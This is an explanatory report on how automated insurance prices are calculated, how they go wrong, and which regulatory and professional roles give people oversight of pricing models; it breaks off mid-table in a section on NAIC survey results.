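# Human oversight of automated insurance pricing and the detection of implausible prices

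## How an automated insurance price is made and how it goes wrong

Automated insurance pricing uses software to set the price of a policy from data about the customer, usually within seconds and without anyone checking the individual quote. It is used mainly for private customers' motor and home insurance. People still approve the pricing models, test them, monitor their results, change individual prices and report suspected faults to someone with the authority to switch a model off. This work is called human oversight, and how likely it is to catch a wrong price depends on how that price was produced.

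### One motor quote, step by step

A driver fills in a form on a comparison site. The head of the group that owns MoneySuperMarket told a House of Lords inquiry that the car insurance form asks for 49 pieces of data and that his site has more than 200 policies (Financial Services Regulation Committee, *The regulation of the consumer insurance market*, 2026). Insurers add other information, such as credit history. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British insurers treat customers, examined firms' pricing models for *General insurance pricing practices* (2019) and found that they used from fewer than 50 to more than 400 factors.

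The insurer uses these data to estimate what the driver's claims will cost, generally in two parts. One model predicts claim frequency, the number of claims per year of cover, and another predicts the average cost of a claim. Suppose the models predict 0.08 claims a year for this driver (eight a year among a hundred such drivers) at £4,000 each. Multiplying the two, which assumes that frequency and cost are independent, gives £320, the policy's expected claim cost, or pure premium.

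The usual tool for both estimates is the generalised linear model (GLM), a regression model that in pricing normally multiplies factors together. It fits the logarithm of expected frequency as a sum of effects, one for each characteristic, so the expected frequency itself is a product. The driver's 0.08 might come from a base frequency of 0.05, times 1.25 for age, times 1.28 for area, times 1.00 for mileage. An actuary can read each number and judge whether it makes sense. *Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans with tree-based machine learning methods* (2019) describes GLMs as by far the most popular pricing models in the industry, typically with a Poisson distribution for the number of claims and a skewed one, such as the gamma, for their cost. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) still calls the GLM the standard framework.

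Gradient boosting builds its prediction from many small decision trees. It might start by giving every driver the portfolio average, say 0.06 claims a year. The first tree splits drivers into a few groups, perhaps by age and mileage, and moves each group's prediction a little towards the claims that group actually made. The next tree does the same with the remaining error, and so on for hundreds or thousands of trees. The method finds combinations of characteristics that nobody thought to put into a GLM. But the result is harder to interpret than a GLM, because mileage appears in many trees, combined with different characteristics, and no single number describes its effect. EIOPA (2021), the European Union's insurance supervisor, points out that a sufficiently complex GLM can be a black box too.

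Expenses and margin come next. The insurer has £60 of fixed expenses per policy and wants 20% of the price for commission and profit. Since that 20% is a share of the final price, it cannot simply be added to the costs. The standard formula, as the Casualty Actuarial Society (2018) teaches it, divides instead:

(£320 + £60) / (1 − 0.20) = £475

Many insurers then adjust the margin for the customer's likely response to price. Only one firm in the FCA's sample applied a uniform margin to all its business. Suppose half of the 20% is commission and half is profit, so that a sale at £475 earns £47.50 and a sale at £460 earns £34. If a demand model estimates a 4% chance of a sale at £475 and 6% at £460, the expected profit per quote is £1.90 at the higher price and £2.04 at the lower, so the insurer cuts the price. But if the true chance at £460 is 5%, the expected profit there is only £1.70, less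 than the insurer would have expected at £475. *Insurance Pricing Optimization via Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) warns that such demand estimates are often biased, partly because past pricing policies determined which prices customers saw.

The last step is to apply limits to the price. A floor stops it from falling below some level, often related to cost, and a cap limits the margin or the increase at renewal. In Britain, rules that the regulator confirmed in May 2021 also tie the renewal price to what an equivalent new customer would pay (Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, 2021). In this example, neither the demand adjustment nor any limit changes the driver's £475 price.

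The factors, formulas and limits together make up the tariff, and the rating engine is the software that applies it and returns the quote. The analysts' model is separate from the tariff, so somebody has to translate the model into the tariff. According to *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026), most insurers' commercial IT systems work with multiplying factors. An insurer that has fitted a gradient boosting model may therefore have to approximate it with a simpler table before the engine can use it.

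### What makes a price implausible

Suppose the driver's mileage is entered as 80,000 instead of 8,000. The mileage factor rises from 1.00 to 1.9, which raises the expected frequency from 0.08 to 0.152 and the pure premium from £320 to £608. The engine returns a price of (£608 + £60) / 0.8 = £835.

A price of £835 does not look odd. The average private motor premium in Britain was £559 in the last quarter of 2025, according to industry figures in Insurance Business' *MoneySuperMarket posts halved net cash as falling UK motor premiums bite*, and with an average at that level, plenty of customers could rightly pay £835. The input was wrong by a factor of ten, yet the price rose by only 76%. Part of the reason is that GLM tariffs often sort mileage into bands. If the top band starts at 30,000 miles, the engine charges the same for 80,000 miles as for 31,000. Decision trees also treat all values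 above their highest split the same way.

A price is implausible, whatever its size, if the customer's true data, the expected claim cost and the insurer's pricing policy do not support it. For someone who really drives 80,000 miles a year, £835 is the sound price and £475 is implausible because it is £360 too low. A sudden rise is a good reason to check the inputs, but it is as consistent with the insurer changing its view of the risk as with a mistake. In one complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British customers and financial firms, a driver's renewal price had risen 61%, from £428.61 to £689.26, and the insurer stood by its calculation.

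A cheaper quote elsewhere is also weak evidence that a price is wrong. Mark Bailie, chief executive of the comparison site Compare the Market, told the Financial Services Regulation Committee that insurers constantly raise prices for risks they hold too much of and lower them for risks they want. He said even the best insurers are rarely the cheapest more than 15% of the time. His business depends on customers switching insurers, but the mechanism he describes would lead firms to quote the same driver different but sound prices.

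The definition also leaves out prices that are high on purpose. The FCA found that 6 million British policyholders paid high prices in 2018 and would have saved about £200 each, or £1.2 billion in total, had they paid the average for their risk. Many insurers were raising margins year after year on customers who did not switch. The FCA's *Premium hikes driven by claims costs* reports that the regulator's later reforms curbed the practice. Those prices were harmful, but a check for malfunction would have passed them because the software was doing what its owners wanted.

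### Five sources of fault

Where a fault enters the pipeline largely determines how many customers it affects. The table applies five invented faults to the £475 example.

| Source | What happens | Price charged | Sound price | Who gets a wrong price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input data | Mileage reads 80,000 instead of 8,000 | £835 | £475 | One customer |
| Badly fitted model | The model predicts 0.08 claims a year for a group that makes 0.10 | £475 | £575 | Everyone in the group |
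| Wrong implementation | The engine holds an age factor of 1.52 where the model has 1.25 | £561 | £475 | Everyone in that age band |
| Drift | Average claim cost has risen 10% since the model was fitted | £475 | £515 | Nearly everyone |
| Interacting commercial rules | Two 10% discounts, meant as alternatives, both apply | £385 | £428 | Everyone who qualifies for both |

An error in the input data usually affects only one price. A customer may mistype an answer, or misstate it to get a lower premium. If one entry in 10,000 is wrong, a form with 49 entries will contain an error in about one of every 200 quotes. Data that the insurer buys can cause errors in many prices at once. *From GLMs to Comprehensive Insurance Pricing*, a handbook for actuaries by Chalk, Deacon and colleagues (2025), describes vendors that score the condition of a roof from aerial images. If a vendor changes its scoring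 method, the same score means something different for every home the insurer quotes.

A badly fitted model misprices whole groups, often because its training data is thin or faulty. Chalk and colleagues describe an example from their own work, in which they modelled aircraft accidents using American public records. The year of manufacture was missing for about 20% of aircraft, so they used the year of the registration certificate instead. Owners get a new certificate when an aircraft changes hands, so some old aircraft were recorded as new. They also wrongly assumed that a missing region meant a foreign owner. Their black-box model then predicted 65% fewer accidents than their GLM for a group defined partly by low aircraft age and foreign ownership, the two fields that contained these errors. They acknowledge that some of the strong patterns they found may come from their data preparation.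 No insurer charged prices based on these predictions, but a reasonable shortcut in preparing motor insurance data could lead to a large difference between two models in the same way.

Implementation faults arise when a sound model is altered on its way into the rating engine. Chalk and colleagues give the example of two aircraft makers, Cessna and Piper, which are coded as 1 and 2 in the training data but the other way round in another dataset. Some software hides this coding from its user. In a live tariff, such a swap would price each make as if it were the other, and checking the model would not reveal the fault because the model itself is correct.

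Drift can happen without anyone making a mistake. The relation between customers' data and their claims may change, as it may have for some occupations when people's driving changed during the COVID-19 pandemic. The mix of customers may also change. For example, an insurer that starts accepting coastal homes after years of refusing them is using its model to price a kind of home that was missing from the data used to build it. Drift starts small and affects thousands of prices before the error in any one of them becomes large.

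Commercial rules that are each sensible can still combine badly. In the table, one discount leaves the insurer a profit of about £5, but both together leave a loss of about £34. Caps and floors can also conflict. If a customer paid £400 last year and renewal increases are capped at 10%, the new price cannot exceed £440. If the expected costs have risen to £668 and a floor forbids selling below cost, no price satisfies both rules, and the result depends on which one the engine applies last. Only customers who meet the conditions for both rules get the odd price, and they may be a few dozen people or a large part of the portfolio.

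Overcharging and undercharging have unequal effects because of how customers behave. Comparison sites list the cheapest policy first, so new customers mostly buy elsewhere if the engine's price is too high, but buy the policy if it is too low. Chalk and colleagues warn that one small mistake in a rating plan may lose more than months of analysis gained. At renewal, overcharging is the greater risk. According to comparison sites, about 60% of British car insurance customers stay with their insurer, and those who do not shop around may keep paying too much.

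### Where a person can step in

Before a model goes live, people can test it and approve or reject it. Because one decision covers every quote the model will produce, a badly fitted model or a bad combination of rules is easiest to stop at this stage. Chalk and colleagues recommend carefully checking the proposed price changes by segment, and peer review both during modelling and after the tariff is in the engine. They claim only that such reviews avoid errors "or at least reduce" them. Approval cannot catch errors in details that customers enter later, such as mileage, or drift that occurs after the model goes live.

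Before a quote goes out, an underwriter (the person who decides whether to accept a risk and on what terms) can read it and hold it back. This review is the only chance for a person to correct a single wrong price before the customer sees it, but mass-market insurers have almost entirely given it up. First Central, a British motor insurer, says in *Optimised technology and data* that it analyses over 500,000 quotes each day. At two minutes per quote, reading them all would take nearly 17,000 hours of work a day, or some 2,400 people on seven-hour shifts. If each review costs £1 and 4% of quotes lead to a sale, the insurer spends £25 on reviews for every policy it sells, more than half of the £47.50 profit in the example. Most of the reviews would be of quotes that nobody accepts, and customers, who expect to see prices at once, would have to wait. It is still feasible for software to pick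 out a few suspicious quotes for a person to read, but the value of doing so depends on how well the software picks them.

Underwriters still commonly price large commercial risks one by one. The premium for a factory or a fleet of ships might be £500,000 a year. With a 10% profit margin, two days of an underwriter's time at £500 a day would use 2% of the profit. The underwriter can also contribute more, because few similar risks exist for a model to learn from and much of the relevant information is in survey reports and conversations with the client. A reviewer of the £835 motor quote has only the form that the pricing engine used. Since the price looks plausible, the reviewer would have to question the mileage to find the fault.

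After the sale, people can compare claims with predictions, investigate complaints, refund customers and withdraw a tariff. Faults that affect thousands of prices show up as patterns at this stage, but claims take months to arrive, and overcharged customers who bought elsewhere do not complain. Staff can also discuss a price with a customer without reviewing it. Some firms in the FCA's 2019 study let front-line staff offer a discount to customers who objected to their renewal price. The system generated the discount from the premium, the number of other products the customer held and the customer's expected lifetime value to the firm. A driver with the wrong mileage on file could therefore have received a discount without anyone correcting the mileage.

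## The roles that rules and professional standards give to people

Most rules on automated pricing assign duties to people who never see an individual quote. Directors are accountable for the models, actuaries judge whether premiums will cover claims, validators test the models, compliance staff check them against the law, and regulators examine the insurer. Only a few rules deal with the person who reads a single output and can change it. Each person's duties for a motor or home policy depend on which rules apply to it, and published guides are sometimes wrong about which ones do.

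### Which rules cover motor and home prices

The heaviest duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 apply to high-risk AI systems. In insurance, these are systems used for risk assessment and pricing of individuals, rather than companies, in life and health insurance, but not in motor or home insurance. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties in July 2026, and they now start on 2 December 2027. Two months later, *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026) still gave August 2026 as the Act's date and described insurance risk assessment as high-risk without limiting this to life and health. It also gave the maximum penalty as €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, but that ceiling applies to prohibited uses of AI. An insurer that breaches the high-risk duties faces up to €15 million or 3%.

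European motor and home insurers must instead follow general insurance law. The Solvency II Directive requires them to have effective governance and internal controls, and the Insurance Distribution Directive requires a process for approving products. EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) explains how these laws apply to AI systems that are neither prohibited nor high-risk. EIOPA wrote it for national supervisors and says that it sets no new requirements. An insurer therefore cannot breach the Opinion itself, but a supervisor can use it to judge whether the insurer has the effective controls that Solvency II requires.

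EIOPA asks insurers to assess how much harm each system could do and then choose controls in proportion. Its criteria include the number of customers affected, how autonomously the system acts, whether customers deal with it directly, and whether the law makes the insurance compulsory. Motor pricing scores highly on all four, so an insurer would struggle to justify light controls for it, even though the AI Act does not class it as high-risk.

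It is less clear whether a GLM is an AI system. The AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. A GLM seems to fit this definition, because software estimates its factors from past claims and uses them to predict the claims of new customers. But the European Commission's guidelines on the definition, which EIOPA reproduces in a footnote, exclude "linear or logistic regression methods" because they do not go beyond basic data processing. The Commission treats many years of established use as a sign of this, and insurers have priced with GLMs for decades. The passage can also be read more narrowly, as excluding only systems that speed up or approximate optimisation methods, such as a learned shortcut for a slow calculation. A pricing GLM does not do this, so under that reading the exclusion would not cover it.

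Whether a generalised linear model (GLM) counts as AI matters little for a motor insurer, since EIOPA points out that insurance law requires proportionate governance of mathematical models either way. It matters more for a health insurer. If GLMs fall outside the definition of AI, an insurer that prices individual health policies with a GLM avoids the AI Act's high-risk duties, while a competitor that uses gradient boosting must meet them.

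In the United States, each state regulates its own insurance market, and the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) drafts common texts for the states to adopt. Its 2023 Model Bulletin states that existing insurance law applies to decisions made with AI, and sets out what regulators expect on governance, documentation, testing and outside suppliers. About 24 states have adopted it, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus*.

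The NAIC has since been drafting the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a set of optional questionnaires that examiners can give insurers. They cover how many AI systems an insurer uses, how it governs them, which models carry high risk and what data they use. Twelve states began a pilot in March 2026, and version 5.0 followed in August, as Mondaq reports. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) describes a later draft, which the NAIC's working group planned to present for adoption at the national meeting in November. The meeting ran from 14 to 17 November, according to Dechert's *NAIC Fall Meeting* (2026). Legal 500's summary is dated 18 November and still describes adoption as a plan, so it is safer to treat version 7.0 as a proposal.

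Canada's federal financial supervisor, OSFI, published its Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline covers both statistical and machine-learning models, so the dispute over GLMs does not arise. The previous version applied to banks and other deposit-takers, and the new one adds insurers. Britain has no AI statute for insurers. The FCA relies on its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and on rules that make named senior managers accountable. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors published an application paper on supervising AI in July 2025, but such papers advise supervisors and place no duties on insurers. Actuarial bodies also set modelling standards that their members must follow.

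| Document | Does it cover motor and home pricing? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | No, only life and health | Binding from 2 December 2027 |
| Solvency II and Insurance Distribution Directives | Yes | Binding, through national law |
| EIOPA's Opinion | Yes, if the model counts as AI | Guidance to supervisors |
| US state rating laws | Yes | Binding |
| NAIC Model Bulletin | Yes, in states that adopt it | Guidance on existing law |
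| NAIC Supplement, version 7.0 | Yes, but examiners may leave out GLMs | Optional questions |
| OSFI Guideline E-23 | Yes | Supervisory expectations from 1 May 2027 |
| British Consumer Duty and senior managers' rules | Yes | Binding |
| Actuarial standards | Yes, where an actuary does the work | Bind the actuary, not the insurer |

### The board and the pricing committee

EIOPA holds board members responsible for the insurer's overall use of AI. They need to know enough about the systems and their risks, and must set the AI policy and communicate it to staff. Its Opinion does not require them to approve particular models. If the rating engine has an age factor of 1.52 where the model has 1.25, the board should have made sure that someone was responsible for comparing the two.

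The board stays responsible when the insurer buys a model from a vendor. EIOPA expects insurers to find out what data the vendor used and what limitations the model has. If the vendor withholds details to protect its intellectual property, the insurer should compensate with contract terms, external audits or its own tests. For example, an insurer that buys roof scores could require the vendor by contract to announce any change of scoring method in advance.

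Britain also holds individuals responsible. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, named people hold senior functions such as chief actuary and chief underwriting officer. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can act against that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This gives the manager a personal reason to keep evidence of how staff tested a tariff and who approved it, though the regime doesn't specify which tests to run.

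American regulators mostly ask insurers about the board's role instead of prescribing it. Under the Model Bulletin, senior managers should run the insurer's AI programme and answer to the board or one of its committees. In version 5.0 of the Supplement, the NAIC asks what part the board or management plays in the programme and how often the board receives reports. New York's insurance regulator addressed pricing more directly in a circular letter of July 2024. The letter makes the board and senior management responsible for overseeing the use of AI and external consumer data in underwriting and pricing. It interprets existing New York law and concentrates on unfair discrimination, so a tariff could pass its tests and still contain a wrong factor that affects all groups equally.

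Colorado has gone further, with binding rules under a 2021 statute. Mondaq writes that the state has yet to adopt its implementing rules, but Lumenova AI (2026), a software vendor, lists an insurance regulation in effect there since November 2023. It first covered life insurers, and the state extended it to private motor and health insurers in October 2025. For models that use external consumer data, the regulation requires board oversight, accountable senior managers and a governance group drawn from several departments. Like New York's letter, it aims mainly at unfair discrimination.

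The pricing committee, usually a group of actuaries, underwriters and commercial managers, approves or rejects a new tariff, and its decision covers every quote that follows. Neither EIOPA nor the NAIC requires insurers to have a pricing committee, though EIOPA suggests an AI or data committee as one possible arrangement. The nearest binding duty in Europe is the product approval process, which requires insurers to test products appropriately, with scenario analyses where relevant, and to keep monitoring them after launch. The insurer decides whether a 3% change to one discount counts as a new product decision or as routine maintenance.

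Version 7.0 of the Supplement would at least expose that choice. According to Legal 500, it adds a question on which material changes trigger a new approval, new validation or closer monitoring, with a list of examples. The question is relevant to faults like the two 10% discounts that were meant as alternatives. The damage comes from applying both, and each discount alone may look too small to bring before a committee.

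### The actuarial function

Solvency II requires every insurer to have an actuarial function, made up of people with actuarial knowledge who report to the board. One of their tasks is to give an opinion on the overall underwriting policy. Under the detailed rules, this opinion must cover, among other things, whether premiums will be enough to pay future claims and expenses, and how inflation and changes in the mix of customers affect this. EIOPA adds that the function is responsible for controls on the AI systems that fall within its tasks.

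This duty is much better suited to detecting premiums that are too low overall than premiums that are too high for some customers. If average claim costs have risen by 10% and the insurer still charges £475 where £515 would be sound, it is short by £40 on each policy, or £4 million on 100,000 policies. An actuary who compares total premiums with expected costs has a good chance of noticing the shortfall. But if a wrong age factor makes the engine charge £561 instead of £475, the insurer collects £86 too much from each customer in that age band, and premiums look more than sufficient. An opinion on sufficiency protects all policyholders by protecting the insurer's solvency, but it gives little protection to a minority who are overcharged.

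Professional standards apply to the individual actuary's work on a model. In the United States, Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56 requires actuaries to understand a model's purpose and limitations and to take reasonable steps to reduce the risk of relying on it, for example by testing it and checking its output. If someone else built the model, the actuary must still make a reasonable attempt to understand it. The standard lets the actuary decide whether to have another professional review the model. Britain's general actuarial standard, TAS 100, also requires models to be fit for their purpose and to have sufficient controls and testing.

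These standards bind actuaries because their professional body can discipline them. A data scientist who is not an actuary has no equivalent duty when building a gradient boosting model. So a professional standard may apply to a pricing model at one insurer but not to the same model at another, depending on who does the work.

### The independent validator

A validator tests a model that somebody else built. Independence matters because an analyst who thought a shortcut in the data was reasonable, as with the aircraft registration dates, would probably think so again when checking the work. However, the requirement for an independent validator is weaker for pricing models than for several other financial models.

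OSFI comes closest to requiring one. Under Guideline E-23, insurers should have reviewers who are independent of a model's developers, and the depth of the review should match the model's risk. They should review the model before it is used and again during its life. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the solvency of British banks and insurers, has published similar principles, but only for banks.

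In Europe, insurers that calculate their capital requirement with their own model must have it independently validated. Solvency II has no equivalent rule for the models that set prices. In its Opinion, EIOPA expects insurers to test uses of AI that could have a high impact on customers or on solvency, before and after release, but its list of roles does not include an independent validator. An insurer could let the development team carry out all these tests and still follow the wording of the Opinion.

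In version 5.0 of the Supplement, the NAIC asks insurers to discuss how they validate models they develop themselves, including whether someone independent of development validates them. The answer helps the examiner decide how closely to look, but the Supplement does not require insurers to hire an independent validator.

Independent validation is hardest for small firms. If three analysts run all the pricing at a regional insurer, one of them can check the others' model but is hardly independent. EIOPA allows insurers to outsource oversight functions as long as they keep the responsibility, so an outside consultant could test the model instead. The rules largely leave open the statistical questions of what a validator should test and against what data.

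### Monitoring, compliance and audit

According to EIOPA, the compliance and audit functions verify that the insurer's use of AI complies with laws and regulations. A data protection officer does the same for personal data. These people can find a forbidden variable in a model, a missing approval or an unsent customer notice. They are less likely to find an implausible price, because a price can comply with every law they check and still be based on a wrong mileage, such as 80,000 instead of 8,000. Auditors can help indirectly by checking that others did their work, for instance that somebody read the monthly monitoring report and acted on it.

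For that monitoring, EIOPA expects insurers to use performance metrics that reveal model drift and degraded data early enough to correct them. It also expects policy documents to define roles and escalation procedures, and staff to have training suited to their roles. "Appropriate guardrails" should ensure that the system works as intended. EIOPA does not define these, but in pricing they could include a cap on price increases or a rule that holds back extreme quotes.

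This leaves the difficult decisions to the insurer. The Opinion contains no threshold for serious drift, no deadline for escalating it and no rule on who may switch off a pricing model. An insurer could satisfy the request for an escalation procedure on paper by writing that analysts should report "significant deviations" to "senior management", but an analyst who saw claims run 6% above prediction in one region would still not know whether to report it.

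European law on digital resilience also requires financial firms to have fall-back plans, which EIOPA describes as a way to keep IT systems running through failures and attacks. A rating engine that responds promptly but returns wrong prices has not failed in that sense, so an insurer could have an excellent plan for an outage but no approved tariff to replace a faulty one.

### The person who reviews an output

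Article 14 of the AI Act is the most detailed European rule on human oversight. It requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies and unexpected results, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output when other information contradicts it. A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An insurer that builds its own life insurance pricing model has both sets of duties.

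Article 14 allows people to oversee a pricing system as a whole, for example by watching a stream of quotes that they can halt, without reading every price. It requires individual checks only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their face or other physical features, where two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. From December 2027, a life insurer could therefore quote automatically and still comply, provided that the people overseeing the system are actually able to notice faults and step in.

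Europe's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it allows such a decision because a contract requires it or the customer consented, the customer can ask for human intervention and contest the result. It is debatable whether a motor quote has a significant enough effect, since a customer can usually buy from another insurer. Customers also have to suspect a fault before asking, and the driver in the earlier example has little reason to suspect one in a price of £835.

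In the United States, version 7.0 of the Supplement comes closest to describing good review. Legal 500 reports that it asks examiners to consider three things about a reviewer:

- whether the person has real authority to reverse, change or escalate a decision, and whether overrides happen and leave a record
- whether the person has the experience and qualifications to evaluate how the AI tool performs
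- whether the design of the review supports effective oversight, which the insurer can demonstrate with measures such as override and escalation rates

The first two are sensible minimum conditions. A call-centre employee who can grant a discount but cannot correct the mileage on file lacks the necessary authority, and a reviewer who has never seen how the tariff works may not know that a factor of 1.9 for mileage is unusual. Both conditions are also fairly easy to check from job descriptions and system permissions.

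The third condition requires evidence of effect, which the European texts do not spell out, but override rates are an ambiguous measure. Suppose two teams each review 10,000 prices, of which 100 are faulty, and each team overrides 200. Both have an override rate of 2%, but the first team corrects 90 of the faulty prices and changes 110 sound ones, while the second corrects 10 and changes 190 sound ones. An examiner can tell the teams apart only by finding out which prices were faulty, perhaps by recalculating a sample or planting known errors.

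Mass-market motor pricing may also have no reviewer to ask about. The NAIC distinguishes between systems that automate a decision without human intervention, systems that augment it by suggesting an answer to a person, and systems that only support it with information. An ordinary motor quote is automated, so the questions about reviewers apply only to the few quotes that the insurer's software holds back, or to staff who handle complaints. In version 5.0, the NAIC also asks insurers whether there is a person in the loop, how they find and resolve errors, and whether they cut staff when they introduced the system. These questions are more useful for motor insurance because an insurer has to answer them even if nobody reviews its quotes.

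### The regulator outside the insurer

American regulators can examine a tariff in a way that most European supervisors cannot. State laws generally forbid rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. An insurer files its base rates, factors and rules with the state, with supporting statistics. Some states must approve the rates before the insurer uses them, while others let the insurer use them first and can object later. For a GLM, an actuary at the state's insurance department can see that drivers in one area pay 1.28 times the base rate and ask for the claims data behind the number.

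Solvency II, by contrast, bars EU countries from systematically requiring non-life insurers to submit their premium scales for prior approval. This helps to explain why EIOPA emphasises the roles inside the insurer so strongly. Supervisors who don't routinely see the scales before customers do have to rely on the people inside the insurer who see them first.

The main argument for treating GLMs more lightly in the Supplement, as Legal 500 gives it, is that rate filings already provide sufficient oversight of these models. Version 6.0 let regulators exclude some or all GLMs from the questions on governance, high-risk models and data. Version 7.0 lets them exclude GLMs entirely, along with other models such as rule-based systems and fixed formulas. This change follows an industry suggestion to judge models by whether they are static and transparent rather than by name.

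Reviewing a filing can catch only some pricing errors. The regulator has a fair chance of catching a badly fitted factor, and perhaps two discounts that should not combine. But the filing cannot show that a customer mistyped their mileage, or that the pricing engine uses 1.52 instead of the correct, filed factor of 1.25. Market conduct examiners, who check how insurers treat customers, can find that kind of engine error by recalculating the price of policies already sold, but only if their sample includes the affected age band. Drift may go unnoticed until the next filing. A static model is especially prone to it because its factors stay the same while repair costs and driving habits change.

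Transparency also depends on what the insurer shows the regulator. An older rating engine may require the insurer to approximate a gradient boosting model with a table of multiplying factors. The reasons for those factors lie in the boosted model, which is much harder to examine than the table. A regulator could exclude the table because it is static and anyone can read it, but without asking where the table came from, the regulator would miss the boosted model.

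The NAIC made the case against a blanket exemption in version 5.0, where it classed GLMs as a machine-learning technique. It wrote that they too need effective governance of data quality, development, validation, implementation and monitoring. A review of filed factors covers the last two least.

Examiners also need to know whether an insurer's answers are true. Version 7.0 pairs questions with requests for documents so that examiners can check management's account of its controls. Several commenters wanted formal standards of evidence, but the working group declined and referred examiners to the NAIC's existing handbooks. Examiners will therefore vary in how hard they test the claim that "a senior analyst reviews all alerts".

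### Proportionality and stricter duties

Insurers argue that heavy questionnaires take effort without making prices safer. In a letter on version 2.0, one trade body asked the NAIC to remove the exhibit on data because it created an "overly burdensome manual process" and some of its categories were unclear. By version 7.0, the NAIC had limited that exhibit to high-risk models and let insurers discuss using their existing inventories instead of filling in new forms. It had also dropped a question about variables that act as proxies for other variables, which industry groups had opposed. The definition of adverse consumer impact still covers effects that break no regulatory standard, and insurers fear that these could include lawful premium increases.

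That wider definition helps find pricing faults. A badly fitted model can overcharge a group of customers without anyone at the insurer knowingly breaking a rule, and an insurer using a definition confined to violations might rate that model as harmless. The insurer already has considerable influence over the rating, because version 5.0 lets it set its own criteria for which models are high-risk, and regulators may accept its materiality threshold if it explains the reasons. An insurer that underestimates a model's risk will therefore report less about it.

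A model's type is also a poor guide to how much oversight it needs. Mondaq's *NAIC Summer Meeting Sharpens Focus On AI, Data, And Technology Governance* describes a presentation to regulators in August 2026 that listed five considerations: the importance of the decision, the system's autonomy, whether the insurer can reconstruct its outputs, how quickly its behaviour can change, and how far the insurer depends on outside suppliers. A motor GLM's outputs are easy to reconstruct, but it operates with a high degree of autonomy. Whether it needs only light oversight depends on how the insurer uses it.

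Cost best supports the insurers' case when the duty is to review individual quotes, which came to £25 per policy sold in the earlier example. Duties that apply to the model as a whole cost far less. If an independent validator spends 60 days on a tariff at £500 a day, the bill is £30,000, or 15p a policy across 200,000 policies. A small insurer with 5,000 policies would pay £6 a policy for the same work. This difference is a good reason to scale the duty to the size of the firm, but cost does little to justify exempting a large motor insurer because its model is a GLM.

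If there is no suitable alternative to a model that is too complex to explain, EIOPA asks for stronger guardrails and more human oversight to compensate. But a reviewer who cannot learn why the model produced a price of £835 has less to go on than one who can read the factors, and adding reviewers does not solve this. EIOPA also suggests using complex models only to challenge and refine traditional ones, which avoids the problem because people can still read the model that sets the price.

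EIOPA plans to look at how far national supervisors' practices have converged in August 2027, two years after its Opinion. By then, supervisors could all ask for the same defined roles, training and escalation procedures without knowing how many faulty prices these catch. The rules and standards do not contain such figures and set no minimum share of faults that oversight must find.

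## What insurers say about the people in their pricing process

Between 2021 and 2025, groups of US state regulators working through the NAIC surveyed private motor, home, life and health insurers in turn about their use of AI, including how much of the decision-making they leave to models. The surveys used the NAIC's three levels of human involvement: automation (no human intervention "on execution"), augmentation and support. For the driver in the earlier example, automation means the engine issues the £475 quote by itself. With augmentation, an underwriter sees a suggested £475 and can choose another price. With support, the underwriter might see only the expected claim cost of £320 and work out the price from that.

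The states ran the surveys under their legal powers to examine insurers, so companies above a certain size had to answer. This largely avoids the common survey problem of only the keenest firms replying. Of the 163 life insurers required to respond, only two did not complete the survey. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), a memo by Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, compares the four results.

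| Insurers | When they answered | Companies | Use, plan to use or explore AI | Do GLMs count as AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | October 2021 | 193 | 88% | No |
| Home | 2022–23 | 194 | 70% | No |
| Life | June 2023 | 163 | 58% | Yes |
| Health | By January 2025 | 93 | 92% | Yes |

The 88% figure for motor insurers includes companies that were only planning or exploring AI use, although Hilton, in *NAIC survey*, reported it under a headline that 88% of insurers "are using" AI. Among the life insurers, 76 used AI and another 18 were planning or exploring it. The percentages also don't measure AI use in pricing specifically, since a motor insurer that used AI only to sort claims would count towards the 88%.

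### Motor and home insurers

The regulators restricted the motor and home surveys to what they called "more advanced" models and excluded GLMs, which set most prices. A rating engine that applies a GLM tariff prices each customer without human review, but its quotes do not appear in these surveys as automated decisions.

Gaffney (2023), in *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis*, reports that 68 of 194 home insurers (35%) used advanced models for rating, mainly for determining rating classes, predicting which customers would stay, and other rate-related work. He gives no counts of human involvement in rating and describes the models only as a mixture of automated and supporting ones. He warns that the answers to some detailed questions are less credible because few companies used such models.

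The figures for underwriting are more precise. Of the advanced models that 91 home insurers used for underwriting, about half automated a decision, a third supported one and a sixth augmented one. Most of the models refused applicants, contributed to refusals or verified the characteristics of a policy. Verification can catch a wrong input before it affects the price, for example by comparing the customer's description of a roof with an aerial photograph. In the earlier motor survey, only 34 companies used advanced models for underwriting.

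Gaffney suggests that insurers made little use of advanced models in rating because state insurance departments require transparency. European supervisors cannot systematically demand premium scales in advance, so European insurers have less reason to avoid these models. The American share of 35% may therefore be a poor estimate for Europe.

### Life insurers

The life survey comes closest to showing where people decide in pricing. For each model they named, companies stated which level of decision it influenced. NAIC's *Life Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* gives these counts, which are of models and not of companies:

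| What the model does | Automates | Augments | Supports | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets pricing assumptions | 5 | 24 | 17 | 1 |
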